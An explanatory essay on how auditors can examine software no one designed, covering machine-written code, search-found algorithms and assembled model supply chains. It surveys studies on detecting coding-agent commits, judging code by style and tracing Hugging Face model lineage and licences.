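# Auditing Algorithms and Software That No Single Person Designed

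## What an audit loses when nobody designed the system

In an audit, someone independent of a system's makers examines it against stated criteria and leaves evidence that others can check. Accountants audit a company's books, and inspectors audit factories, hospitals and aircraft. Auditors have also examined software for decades, mostly in industries where a fault can kill people. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, trace the practice in aerospace back to the 1960s and describe similar audits of suppliers of medical devices and military software.

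Software auditing developed around programs that engineers designed and wrote, and an auditor could usually ask them why a program worked as it did. A growing share of software is now written by language models, found by automated searches, or assembled by companies from models and services that other companies run. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore produce prose or source code on request.) Often nobody can say why the resulting system has the form it has, so the auditor has to work without much of what earlier auditors relied on.

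### The conditions of an audit

Aircraft certification gives the clearest picture of a strict audit. As Davis and her co-authors describe it, the process sets three conditions:

- The auditors are independent and come from outside the organisation that built the system.
- They work systematically under a standard or a certification framework, and other people can trace what they did.
- They gather evidence at the level where the fault would occur, so that a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

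The condition about levels is the least obvious of these, but the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why it matters. According to the incident analyses that Davis and colleagues cite, an update to the aircraft's control software had gone into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering related errors. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the gap in the pilots' training. A system integration audit looks for this sort of failure in how components, systems and their surroundings work together.

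The word "audit" has a much looser meaning in AI. Davis and colleagues, who reviewed 58 audits and audit proposals concerned with integration, cite earlier surveys which found that practices called audits often lack independent oversight. They also cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI covered the model and only 3% covered the full system. An examination that doesn't meet the aerospace conditions may still find real faults, but it gives an outsider much less reason to trust a clean result.

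### What a designer gives an auditor

Suppose a lender uses a program to charge late fees. An auditor reads the code and finds that it waives the fee when a payment arrives one day late, but only in December. The code is easy to follow, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the December rule is a mistake, a holiday concession, or a legal requirement in one of the places where the lender does business.

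A designer could settle this by saying what she intended, ideally by pointing to a specification, a statement of what a program must do that is precise enough to test or prove the program against. She could also produce the design rationale, the recorded reasons for building the system one way and not another. She might know limits that appear nowhere in the code, for instance that the team never had business loans in mind when writing it. And she could answer follow-up questions, which no document can do. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes this last point about accountability in general, distinguishing the phase of handing over information from the phase of explanation or justification, in which the people asking can probe the logic behind a decision.

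*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) lists the questions a full account of a design should answer. How did the requirements come about, and who set them? Which alternatives did the designers consider, and why did they reject them? Was a bad outcome specific to one design, or would any of them have led to it? How does anyone know that the system meets its requirements in practice?

Kroll's discussion of COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that an arrested person will be arrested again, shows what such answers add. The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores from outside, without the designers' help, and found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll notes that this disparity follows mathematically from the different arrest rates in the area combined with a design requirement that scores correspond to risk equally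 for all. An auditor who knows about the requirement can see that a coding error did not cause the disparity, and can ask whether the requirement was the right one.

An auditor may struggle to learn the reason for a rule even when a person wrote it. Kroll calls insufficiently documented development "remarkably common", and engineers forget things and change jobs. But if a person wrote the December rule, a reason for it probably existed at some point, and an auditor has a chance of recovering it from an old email or a former employee. If nobody designed the rule, there may be no such reason for the auditor to find.

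The auditor still has the system itself, its behaviour under test, any instructions and logs that somebody kept, and the people who approved it and now run it. The auditor can also ask a language model why the December rule is there, but the model generates its answer after the event, and that answer may have no connection with whatever led to the rule. Kroll warns that explanations of a system's behaviour can turn into "just-so" stories that make a wrong account more believable, and this warning seems to apply with some force to the model's answer.

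### Three origins

The phrase "nobody designed it" covers at least three situations, and they leave an auditor with different materials.

Machine-written code is source code that a language model produced, whether or not a person edited or approved it. Much of it comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit changes to a codebase with little step-by-step instruction. The changes typically arrive as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody should review before it becomes part of the codebase. The late-fee program could easily have such a history. A manager asks for fewer complaints about fees over the holidays, a coding agent submits four hundred lines of changes, and an engineer sees that the tests pass and accepts them. The manager intended a result and the engineer approved the code, but neither of them chose the month of December or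 the figure of one day.

A search-made algorithm comes from a program that generates many candidates and keeps those that score best. The part that scores them is called the evaluator. Say the same lender wants a rule for ordering the jobs that its computers run overnight. A search tries a hundred thousand rules, and the evaluator runs each one on last year's jobs and measures how soon the last job finishes. The winning rule multiplies the size of certain jobs by 0.37. The search kept that number because rules containing it finished the jobs sooner, and no one reasoned their way to it. The auditor can still read the evaluator, which a person usually wrote, to learn exactly what the search rewarded. But the evaluator gives no information about anything its author left out. If it measures only when the whole batch finishes, a rule can win even if it leaves a small, urgent job waiting until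 dawn.

Search also changes the record of rejected alternatives. A human designer considers a handful of options and can explain why she rejected each one. A search can log every candidate it discarded, which makes the record far more complete, but the only reason for each rejection is a lower score.

A combined system consists of models, code or services made by several parties or several AI agents. Each part may have a good designer even though nobody designed the whole. Davis and colleagues give the example of Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up that relied on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Belo lost access without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 downstream accounts, and its only recourse was a Google Form. An auditor could have read every line of Belo's own code and found nothing wrong, because the weakness was Belo's dependence on another company's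 decisions.

For a combined system, an auditor most wants a bill of materials and the lineage of each component. The bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components with their versions and origins. The lineage is a record of which models, data and code went into each component.

Real systems mix these origins. A language model can propose the candidates in an automated search, and a coding agent can write the code that connects one company's service to another's. The distinction still helps an auditor work out where to find evidence of what people intended, which might remain in different places: the request and the review for machine-written code, the evaluator for an algorithm found by search, and the contracts and interface documents for a combined system.

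### Opacity and many hands

Older work on algorithms explains in two ways why outsiders cannot understand or answer for a system. Both explanations help with systems that nobody designed, though neither fits them exactly.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguished three kinds of opacity. The simplest is secrecy, where a company or a state does not disclose how a system works. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since people who cannot read code cannot follow it even when it is public. The third comes from scale and complexity. Machine-learning systems handle so many variables, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even a trained person with full access struggles to follow them.

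Combined systems make secrecy worse. The company that assembles one often cannot see inside the parts it rents, so a supplier may still block an auditor who has the company's full cooperation. Machine-written code has less of this problem because the owner normally holds the source. But it worsens the literacy problem in a way that Burrell's readers in 2016 had less reason to expect, because a person can now commission and use a program that he could not have written and cannot read. The volume of machine-written code also adds to the problem of scale. A search-made algorithm may be only a few lines long, and its difficulty is closer to the mismatch that Burrell described between mathematical optimisation and human reasoning. The search optimised a score, which included ease of understanding only if somebody added it.

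Yet secrecy, illiteracy and scale only keep a reader from finding something that exists. In principle, an auditor can overcome secrecy with a court order, illiteracy with an expert's help, and scale with enough time and tools. But these methods can't recover the reason for the December rule if there never was one.

The problem of "many hands" concerns blame more than understanding. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it for computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to it. When a system built by many people does harm, the most visible causes of the harm often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". Nissenbaum found this at four levels. First, no one in the organisations that produce software is responsible for all the development decisions. Second,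 separate groups of engineers within them write separate modules and draw on software from elsewhere. Third, the finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable or fit badly with it. Fourth, hardware makes it hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the interface between them was at fault.

Cooper and colleagues extend the problem to machine learning. One group frames the task and collects the data, another picks a type of model, a third trains many versions and selects one, and a fourth monitors it in use. Any of these groups may start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address. But moral responsibility requires more than a list of contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the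 usual condition that a person must have been able to influence the event in some way, and notes that computing can obscure the connection between what someone did and what followed.

Combined systems worsen the problem of many hands by adding suppliers, and suppliers of suppliers. Machine-written code can instead reduce the people involved to two or three who are easy to name, but none of whom made the decision that turned out to matter. People may then be tempted to blame the model, which is another of Nissenbaum's barriers, the computer as scapegoat. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet played a causal part but intended nothing. Search-made algorithms also involve few people, but they leave the auditor better placed than machine-written code does, because whoever wrote the evaluator decided what would count as good.

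### An early statement of the worry

People who followed the internet closely were voicing versions of this concern in 2016. Between 1 July and 12 August that year, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked nearly 8,000 experts and interested members of the public whether the overall effect of algorithms would be good or bad for individuals and society. Of the 1,302 who answered, 38% expected the positives to outweigh the negatives, 37% expected the reverse, and 25% expected the two to be about equal. Some 728 explained their answers in writing.

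Pew Research Center's *Theme 7*, the part of the resulting report on literacy, transparency and oversight, divided those who doubted oversight would work into two main groups. One group expected corporate and government interests to defeat it. The other thought the systems were too vast and complex, and growing too quickly, for anyone to oversee. An anonymous respondent in the second group wrote that algorithms were too complicated "to ever be transparent or to ever be completely safe". Another pointed to stock-trading algorithms, which react to one another faster than people can and together produce behaviour that their creators could not have predicted. Robert Bell of the Intelligent Community Forum found calls for transparency ironic because creators themselves increasingly did not know what went on inside the black box.

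Joshua Segall, a software engineer, thought that the statistical tools for assessing the impact of algorithms already existed, but that the complexity of the systems under study would still make the work difficult. Many other respondents asked for more accountability, with proposals that ranged from public training data to new forms of code review.

The percentages deserve little weight because Pew did not draw a random sample, invitees could pass the survey on, and Pew says the results do not generalize to any wider population. The written answers are more interesting and show how the worry has changed. Most of these respondents had in mind programs that companies wrote and kept secret, or rules that a program had learned from data. Bell's black box still had creators, even if they had lost track of what was in it.

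### Kroll's objection

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks much of this talk of black boxes rests on a mistake. If he is right, a missing designer matters much less than it seems to.

He begins from the fact that people put software to use for a purpose. Somebody decided that this system was suitable for this job, and must have had reasons for thinking so. Other people can examine those reasons, and set requirements for them, even when the mechanism is very hard to follow. Calling the system inscrutable is therefore a category error, because it treats a human decision as a property of a machine. He concludes that "no system is wholly inscrutable".

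Kroll describes two ways to understand a system and borrows their names from logic, where an intensional definition gives the rule for membership of a collection and an extensional one lists the members. Intensional understanding of software comes from its goals, requirements and the reasons for its design. Extensional understanding comes from its inputs, outputs and their consequences in the world, as in the COMPAS study. An investigator who can't use one approach can often use the other.

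Kroll argues that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain a system, since aircraft are complicated too and aviation still makes robust guarantees of safety. It may be hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but advertising companies measure their systems closely enough to know that the systems make money, so the missing explanation is a choice about what to build. He accepts that mathematics limits what anyone can prove about an arbitrary program, but says that engineers can design their systems to avoid those limits. Kroll calls it malpractice when an organisation applies a learning method to data without asking what the result should capture, and then cannot account for what it does. He compares this to medicine, where we hold doctors to a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome.

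He also doesn't think auditors should demand an explanation for each output. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. An explanation could accurately give a borrower's clothes as the reason for a loan, but the model would still be bad, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and a borrower can put on a suit. Careful validation should reject the model before any customer receives an explanation.

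Much of this still applies when nobody designed the system. The lender chose to charge fees with the program, so it must answer questions about the program even if a coding agent wrote it. The same goes for a company that adopts a rule produced by automated search or builds its product on a rented model. By Kroll's argument, someone still owes an answer, and that answer should give grounds for believing that the system is fit for its use. *Transparency as design publicity* builds on his work to propose a form of transparency that would let the public judge whether the use of an algorithm is justified.

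The intensional half suffers more. "All software is designed and built by people", Kroll wrote in 2018, and he assumed that responsible organisations leave traces of their decisions and that information about design choices is always available. For the December rule, that information might be one sentence from a manager and a click on a button marked "approve". He also counts tests as a defence against opacity, because a reviewer can read them alongside the code and they are often the most up-to-date statement of what a program should do. This works well when the tests come from someone who knew the intention. If the same coding agent wrote both the fee program and its tests from the same misreading of the request, the tests will pass without revealing the mistake.

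That makes auditors rely more on the extensional route, which examines a system's inputs and outputs. Kroll concedes that such audits can never guarantee that they will uncover the whole mechanism. An auditor who tests the fee program in March with March dates, for example, will not see the December rule. Kroll adds that good audit data may have no effect if the authorities fail to act on it.

Kroll's position also seems open to dispute on whether evidence of fitness is enough when nobody understands the system. He thinks it often can be, because we rely on human decision-makers without knowing the precise mechanism of their decisions, and careful validation matters more to him than mechanistic detail. This is persuasive if neither the system nor the world changes. But Kroll also insists that the world drifts away from the assumptions behind a system, which is why he wants regular measurement.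 Measurement may show the lender that its fees have started to go wrong, but repairing them safely takes somebody who knows what the program assumes. A comprehension audit directly checks whether the people responsible for a system understand it, as distinct from whether it works.

The argument places a burden on whoever deploys a system, but most of the work of meeting it remains. Someone has to define adequate evidence, because a charge of malpractice means little without that standard. Someone also has to gather the evidence and keep the requests, evaluators and review comments that serve in place of a designer's reasons. The auditor has to know which parts of the system have no author, which the code may not show.

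## Finding out which parts were written by machines

An auditor who learns that a coding agent wrote the December rule can stop looking for the employee who thought of it. Source code often looks much the same whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the auditor works mainly from traces outside the code. Most of these are in the records of Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes. Git stores each saved set of changes as a commit, with an author's name, a date and a message. A project's files and its commit history make up a repository. Many teams keep their repositories on GitHub, a hosting site where they also discuss and merge proposed changes, called pull requests.

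### Traces around the code

The most reliable trace is a bot account. Some agents, such as the commercial agent Devin, commit under their own name and email address, and an exact match on that address is almost never wrong. But a search for bot accounts misses every agent that commits under the developer's name, and a team can lose the trace by having its agent do so.

Many agents sign the commit message instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a line that names Claude as co-author. Aider, an open-source agent, puts its name in brackets after the developer's. These signatures identify agents that have no account, but they are easy to remove. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code has a setting that turns its signature off, and reports projects whose written instructions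 forbid the agent to sign. The agent's signature is also missing when a developer lets it edit the files and then commits the work by hand.

Agent configuration files can reveal some of this unsigned work. Developers write instructions for an agent in files with standard names, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and often store them in the repository. Such a file shows that somebody set up an agent, but it doesn't show which lines the agent wrote, and the team may have stopped using the agent after a day. AGENTS.md doesn't show which agent the team set up either, because dozens of agents now read it. Developers can also keep these files only on their own machines by naming them in .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out, though their names in that list are still weak evidence that somebody set up an agent.

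Pull request metadata can identify an agent's work when the commits don't. OpenAI's agent Codex usually leaves commits unsigned, but it works on branches whose names begin with "codex/", and its pull requests often have a matching label. Users can change the branch prefix, and Robbes and his co-authors came across a developer who had automated removing the labels. GitHub stores pull requests outside the Git repository, so an auditor who receives only a copy of the repository won't see them.

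Git can show which commit last changed each line of a file, so an auditor can use it to connect a signed commit to particular lines. But if an engineer later reformats lines that an agent wrote, Git will show the engineer's name for them, even if the agent's commit was signed.

### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much these choices matter. They searched December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories. They looked for bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, agent names attached to authors' names, and configuration files.

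The main example is Claude Code in the October 2025 snapshot. A search for commits authored from Anthropic's no-reply address found 28,154. A search for Claude's signatures in commit messages added 821,824, for a stated total of 850,157. The address search alone therefore found only 3.3% of that total.

Khosravani and Mockus conclude that an auditor needs several methods. Their results also suggest that the choice of method can matter more than the number of methods. The bot account search and the message search for Claude Code had 21,971 commits in common, so the message search on its own must have found about 844,000, or 99% of the total. The bot account was the wrong place to look for Claude Code's commits, although it is the right place for other agents.

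To validate the searches, the researchers drew samples of the matches and labelled 495 of them by hand, by their count. This measured precision, the share of matches that were correct:

| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Message signature | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Agent name after author's name | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | not measured | 92.0% |

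The samples were small, between 38 and 95 items each. Searching for the AI model Claude as an author can produce errors because the search also finds people with that name.

The 75% matters for the main example. Khosravani and Mockus call their total a lower bound because some agents leave no trace at all, but a total that contains false matches can also be too high. Leaving out Replit, a coding service for which the first search pattern was faulty, 77.6% of the October signature matches were correct. That sample mixed several agents, so it gives no rate for Claude Code alone. If the same rate did apply, the total would fall to about 660,000 and the bot-account share would rise to a little over 4%. The undercount would still be more than twentyfold. (The paper also has small errors of addition: the parts of the Claude Code total come to 849,978, and the sample sizes to 485. Neither affects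 the argument.)

Precision does not measure recall, the share of all machine-written commits that a search finds. Nobody knows the recall here because nobody has a complete list of those commits.

Of 146 correct signature matches, the researchers judged that an agent had produced 139 of the commits and that a person had written the other seven with some help from an agent. They still advise reading a signature only as a sign that an agent was involved in the commit, since readers can't tell from the message how much a person changed before saving.

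### Commits and pull requests

Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a separate collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents, and the two sources ranked the agents in nearly opposite order. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 commits in the census. Claude Code had 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. Cursor had almost 33,000 pull requests and no commits.

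The difference comes from how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor run on their makers' servers and deliver finished work as a pull request. Teams often "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can remove the agent's name. Claude Code typically runs on a developer's machine and commits directly, so there may be no pull request to count. The commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev recorded Codex. A count of pull requests missed 79% of the repositories where the commit search had found Claude Code over the same months.

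The separation isn't complete, since Copilot and Devin appear in large numbers in both. The choice of record also affects what an agent appears to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. An auditor who looked only at Devin's commits might think it was a maintenance tool.

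### How many projects use agents

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated how many GitHub projects use a coding agent at all by combining evidence from files, commits and pull requests. They included only projects with at least 10 stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and left out copies of other projects. In October 2025 they estimated that 15–19% of projects showed traces of agents. By February 2026 the estimate had risen to between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 projects.

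The lower figure is a direct count. Agent files, or mentions of them in .gitignore, appeared in 15,467 projects, and another 12,951 had agent commits but no agent files. The total is 28,418 projects, or 22.2%.

The higher figure includes an estimate of hidden use. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had detectable agent commits. If users without files hide their commits equally often, the 12,951 projects found by commits alone represent about 21,200 (12,951 divided by 0.61), and the total rises to 28.7%. The researchers call this a very rough approximation because they cannot observe the projects it adds.

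Robbes, Matricon and colleagues repeated the analysis in April 2026 on projects created after August 2025 (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026). Between 71.8% and 76.2% of the 12,794 new projects showed signs of coding agents, compared with 26.5–32.9% of the older projects at the same date.

False matches probably don't explain much of this. For the February study, two people checked each of roughly 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests. They found eight clear errors among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, along with a few dozen borderline cases. A genuine file can also remain in a project that no longer uses the agent. But the researchers examined 500 projects whose share of agent commits had fallen to zero, and half had since added or edited an agent file, which people rarely do for a tool they have abandoned.

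The best evidence that agent-written commits are undercounted comes from the commits that looked human. These added a median of 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly began to write commits three times as long. They suspect, but haven't confirmed, that agents wrote many of them.

The 72–76% figure could also be too high. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits within a few months of its creation. Agents make that easier, so projects that use them may be overrepresented.

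### Judging code by its style

A classifier that judges style doesn't depend on anyone leaving a trace. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained one on Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Their human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable code generators existed. To get a machine-written counterpart to each, they had one language model describe the function in English and a second write a new function from the description.

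Given one human-written and one machine-written function from data it had not trained on, the classifier would rank the machine-written one as more likely to be machine-written about 96% of the time. The researchers applied it to GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by US contributors in December 2024. The version published in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), gives 29%, based on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* dates the estimate to the end of 2024, but its headline overstates the finding, which covers only Python code on GitHub by US contributors.

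Other tests give less reason to trust such classifiers on unfamiliar code. SemEval, a series of research competitions in language processing, included a 2026 task on detecting machine-written code. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), entrants trained their classifiers on 500,000 samples of algorithmic code in Python, C++ and Java. The test added five other languages, and research and production code.

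The organisers scored entries by macro F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the macro version averages it over the categories, so a detector can't score well by ignoring one of them. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports that its detector scored 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on the test. The detector in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) scored 0.789 on the unfamiliar material, compared with 0.305 for a standard baseline model. An auditor who hears that a detector is 99% accurate should therefore ask what code it was tested on.

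Editing makes the task harder. *Science*'s classifier and the main SemEval task both treat each piece of code as written by either a person or a machine, but much real code has been written or edited by both. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes another part of the competition, on mixed code and code altered to hide its origin. *AICD Bench* (2026), a large collection of detection tests, found that current detectors did particularly badly on these two kinds. *Droid* (2025) adds a third category for code that a machine has refined. It also compares two earlier detectors that caught most disguised machine code but struggled to recognise human code, which suggests that they caught the disguised samples partly by labelling too much code as machine-written.

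In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) found a more extreme case, in which two dedicated detectors labelled almost every sample as AI-written. Only half the samples in each comparison were AI-written, so both detectors scored 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Djire also asked general-purpose language models whether a human or an AI had written the code. The best of them, GPT-5-mini, reached F1 scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, but its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when Djire prompted it to consider wording and purpose first.

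The test doesn't establish Djire's explanation that the detectors failed because of their age, as code generators had changed. It used 18 programming problems and seven generators from 2024 or earlier, including ChatGPT, whose code one of the failed detectors was built to recognise. The result shows that a detector can fail on a new dataset, but it doesn't show how well any of them handle code from the models developers use now. *AICD Bench* gives some reason for pessimism, since detectors in its tests generalised poorly from one family of generators to another.

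Errors of this size can badly distort a count. Suppose the lender has 1,000 functions, of which a model wrote 50, and a detector judges 85% of each kind correctly. It will flag about 42 of the machine-written functions and about 142 of the human ones, and the auditor will report 18% where the truth is 5%. If the auditor knows the error rates, there is a correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

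Here that gives (0.185 − 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.15), or 5%. The auditor can measure the false-alarm rate on the lender's own code from before 2021, since people wrote nearly all of it. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires code that someone has recorded as written by the lender's current agents. The correction fixes only the total, so the auditor still won't know which of the 184 flagged functions a model wrote.

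### Why the published shares do not compare

Daniotti and colleagues observed that their 30% was close to what Microsoft and Google were claiming for their own code in 2025. Company figures have since gone much higher. Google has given a figure of 75% of its new code, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Set beside the research estimates, these might look like points on one rising line:

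| Share | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | Commits in March 2026, in open-source projects with at least one agent commit | Khosravani and Mockus |
| 29% | Python functions by US GitHub users, end of 2024 | *Who is using AI to code?* |
| 26–33% | Older GitHub projects, April 2026 | Robbes and colleagues |
| 72–76% | GitHub projects created after August 2025 | Robbes and colleagues |
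| 75% | New code at Google | Company statement |
| Over 80% | Merged code at Anthropic, May 2026 | Company statement |

Each row counts something different. Suppose a team makes 100 commits in a month. An agent writes 10 of them at 400 lines each, and people write the other 90 at 20 lines each. The agent has written 10% of the commits and 69% of the lines. If its work arrived in one pull request out of 20, it accounts for 5% of the pull requests. Measured by project, adoption is 100%, and it would be 100% even if the agent had written only one commit.

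The company figures depend on what is counted. "New code" may include drafts that a team later discards, whereas "merged code" does not. A company also has to decide whether a line counts as machine-written if an engineer accepted a suggested ending for it or rewrote half of it. Companies can record what their tools generate, while outside researchers have to infer it afterwards. But companies also sell these tools, so they have a reason to prefer a high number. An auditor should ask for the counting rule before repeating the percentage. None of these percentages measures how much of the code a person reviewed.

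### What an auditor can put in a report

An auditor can usually report a minimum and the method used to find it. Suppose the lender's repository has 1,400 commits from the past year, and 320 carry an agent's signature. The auditor checks 100 of those by hand and finds 95 genuine. The auditor can then report that agents contributed to roughly 300 commits, or a little over a fifth, and that the true number may be higher because the search could not find unsigned work. The report should list the signatures and dates searched so that someone else can repeat the search.

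The other 1,080 commits are of unknown origin. Calling them human-written would repeat the error that Robbes and his colleagues suspect in their own data. If the repository contains a CLAUDE.md file edited last month but hardly any signed commits, the auditor can report that the team probably uses an agent, but that how much it uses the agent is unknown. The next step is to ask the developers and check the agent's settings, which may show that someone turned the signature off.

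False alarms can push a style classifier's count of machine-written files above the true number, so the count can't be treated as a minimum. The classifier can help an auditor decide which files to ask about first, but a high score on one file is weak evidence of who wrote it.

For the December rule, the auditor would find the commit that introduced it and look for a signature showing that an agent took part. Even with a signature, the manager might have typed the rule into the request, so the auditor should ask both the manager and the engineer who approved the commit before recording that nobody chose the rule.

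## Tracing where the components came from

A program's commit history covers only the work its own team saved. Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads customers' letters and picks out requests to waive a late fee. An engineer downloads the model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and writes a few lines of code to run it. Git shows who added those lines, but the model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody at the lender helped choose. The auditor has to trace the model's lineage to learn where the weights came from.

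### How one model comes from another

Developers rarely train a large model from scratch, because starting from an existing one is much cheaper. In fine-tuning, a developer takes an existing model and continues training it on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as customer letters. This can change all the weights, or the developer can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, for the model to use alongside them. Many developers then quantise the result, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

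Merging combines the weights of two or more models without any further training. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights:

new weight = λ × (weight in model A) + (1 − λ) × (weight in model B)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much model A contributes. If λ is 0.75, and a weight is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, the merged weight is 0.65. The source models are normally fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Another method, task arithmetic, subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned version, scales the differences and adds them to the base.

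In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The student doesn't need to contain any of the teacher's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. By that definition, a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers has no parent, even though the teacher shaped its behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask which models produced the training data as well as which model supplied the weights.

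### When a search chooses the recipe

Anyone merging models has to choose the source models and the settings. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people consider this "a form of black art", and describes an automated search that chooses the settings.

To build a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, the researchers merged one model fine-tuned for Japanese with two fine-tuned for maths in English, all descended from the same base. For each of the three, the merging recipe set how heavily to weight the model's changes to the base and what share of those changes to keep. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 combinations of these six numbers. Each merged model's score was the share of 1,069 problems it answered correctly with its reasoning in Japanese.

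On 250 other problems, the winning model scored 52.0%. The best of the three sources scored 30.0%, and a merge of the same sources by the same method with commonly used settings scored 35.2%. The researchers also ran a search that left the weights unchanged and chose a path through the layers of two models. Combining both searches raised the maths score to 55.2%, but the average on general tests of Japanese fell from 70.5 to 66.2.

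An auditor of this model would have its exact recipe but very little explanation for it. For example, the search had kept an unusually large share of the Japanese model's changes, and the researchers could only conjecture why. The auditor also could not trace the components back past the source models, because the makers of the two maths models and of the Japanese model's immediate ancestor had not released their training data.

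Such searches may become more common. According to *Model Merging* (2026), evolutionary search takes a lot of computation because it has to test so many candidates. But *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that finds competitive recipes with far fewer tests. It also describes a software library that makes evolutionary merging easy to run.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

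When someone uploads a model derived from another to Hugging Face, they can name its parent in the metadata, a set of short machine-readable labels. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM model and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own. Many trees have this shape, with numerous children of one popular model and few later generations, but some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

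Documentation tends to get shorter further down these trees. About 67% of the models had a model card, a document describing a model's uses, performance and limits. Among related models with cards, the parent's card was about twice as long as the child's on average. About 30% of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of them.

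A derived model's licence can also differ from its parent's. This was true of 15% of some 320,000 parent–child links, and the changes tended to run from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement and its limits on use. When models derived from Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which don't limit use. Laufer and colleagues say such changes might breach the original terms, but they can't be sure because the licence label doesn't show whether the owner gave permission.

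*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) applied a set of licence rules to 908,449 models with a recorded parent or child, and found a risk or conflict in 55.46% of them. The most common problem by far was a missing or unknown licence, which affected 50.6% of the models. An auditor has more reason to suspect an actual breach in the about 13% of models that broke a rule on carrying restrictive terms forward.

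MIT, Apache-2.0 and similar permissive licences let people reuse a work if they keep the licence text and the copyright notice, but a model labelled with one of these licences may not include them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked the files of 4,077 models with such labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and the notice. Of the GitHub applications it checked, 74.2% had both, so people who share code include them much more often than people who share models.

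Estimates of how many models disclose their training data vary with the models counted. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) gives 7.1% for Hugging Face as a whole, while *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models that found 14%. Jewitt and colleagues began with models that at least one user had "liked", added their ancestors, and accepted a dataset that any ancestor had declared. They could identify training data for 39,942 of 152,246 models, or 26%. Even on this generous count, an auditor who picks one of these models will usually be unable to find out what it was trained on.

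All these studies depend on what uploaders chose to record. Laufer and colleagues could count only recorded links, so a model with no recorded parent may be an original or an unlabelled copy. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) recovers some missing links by checking several metadata fields instead of one, but this doesn't help if the uploader left all of them blank.

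### What a model can inherit

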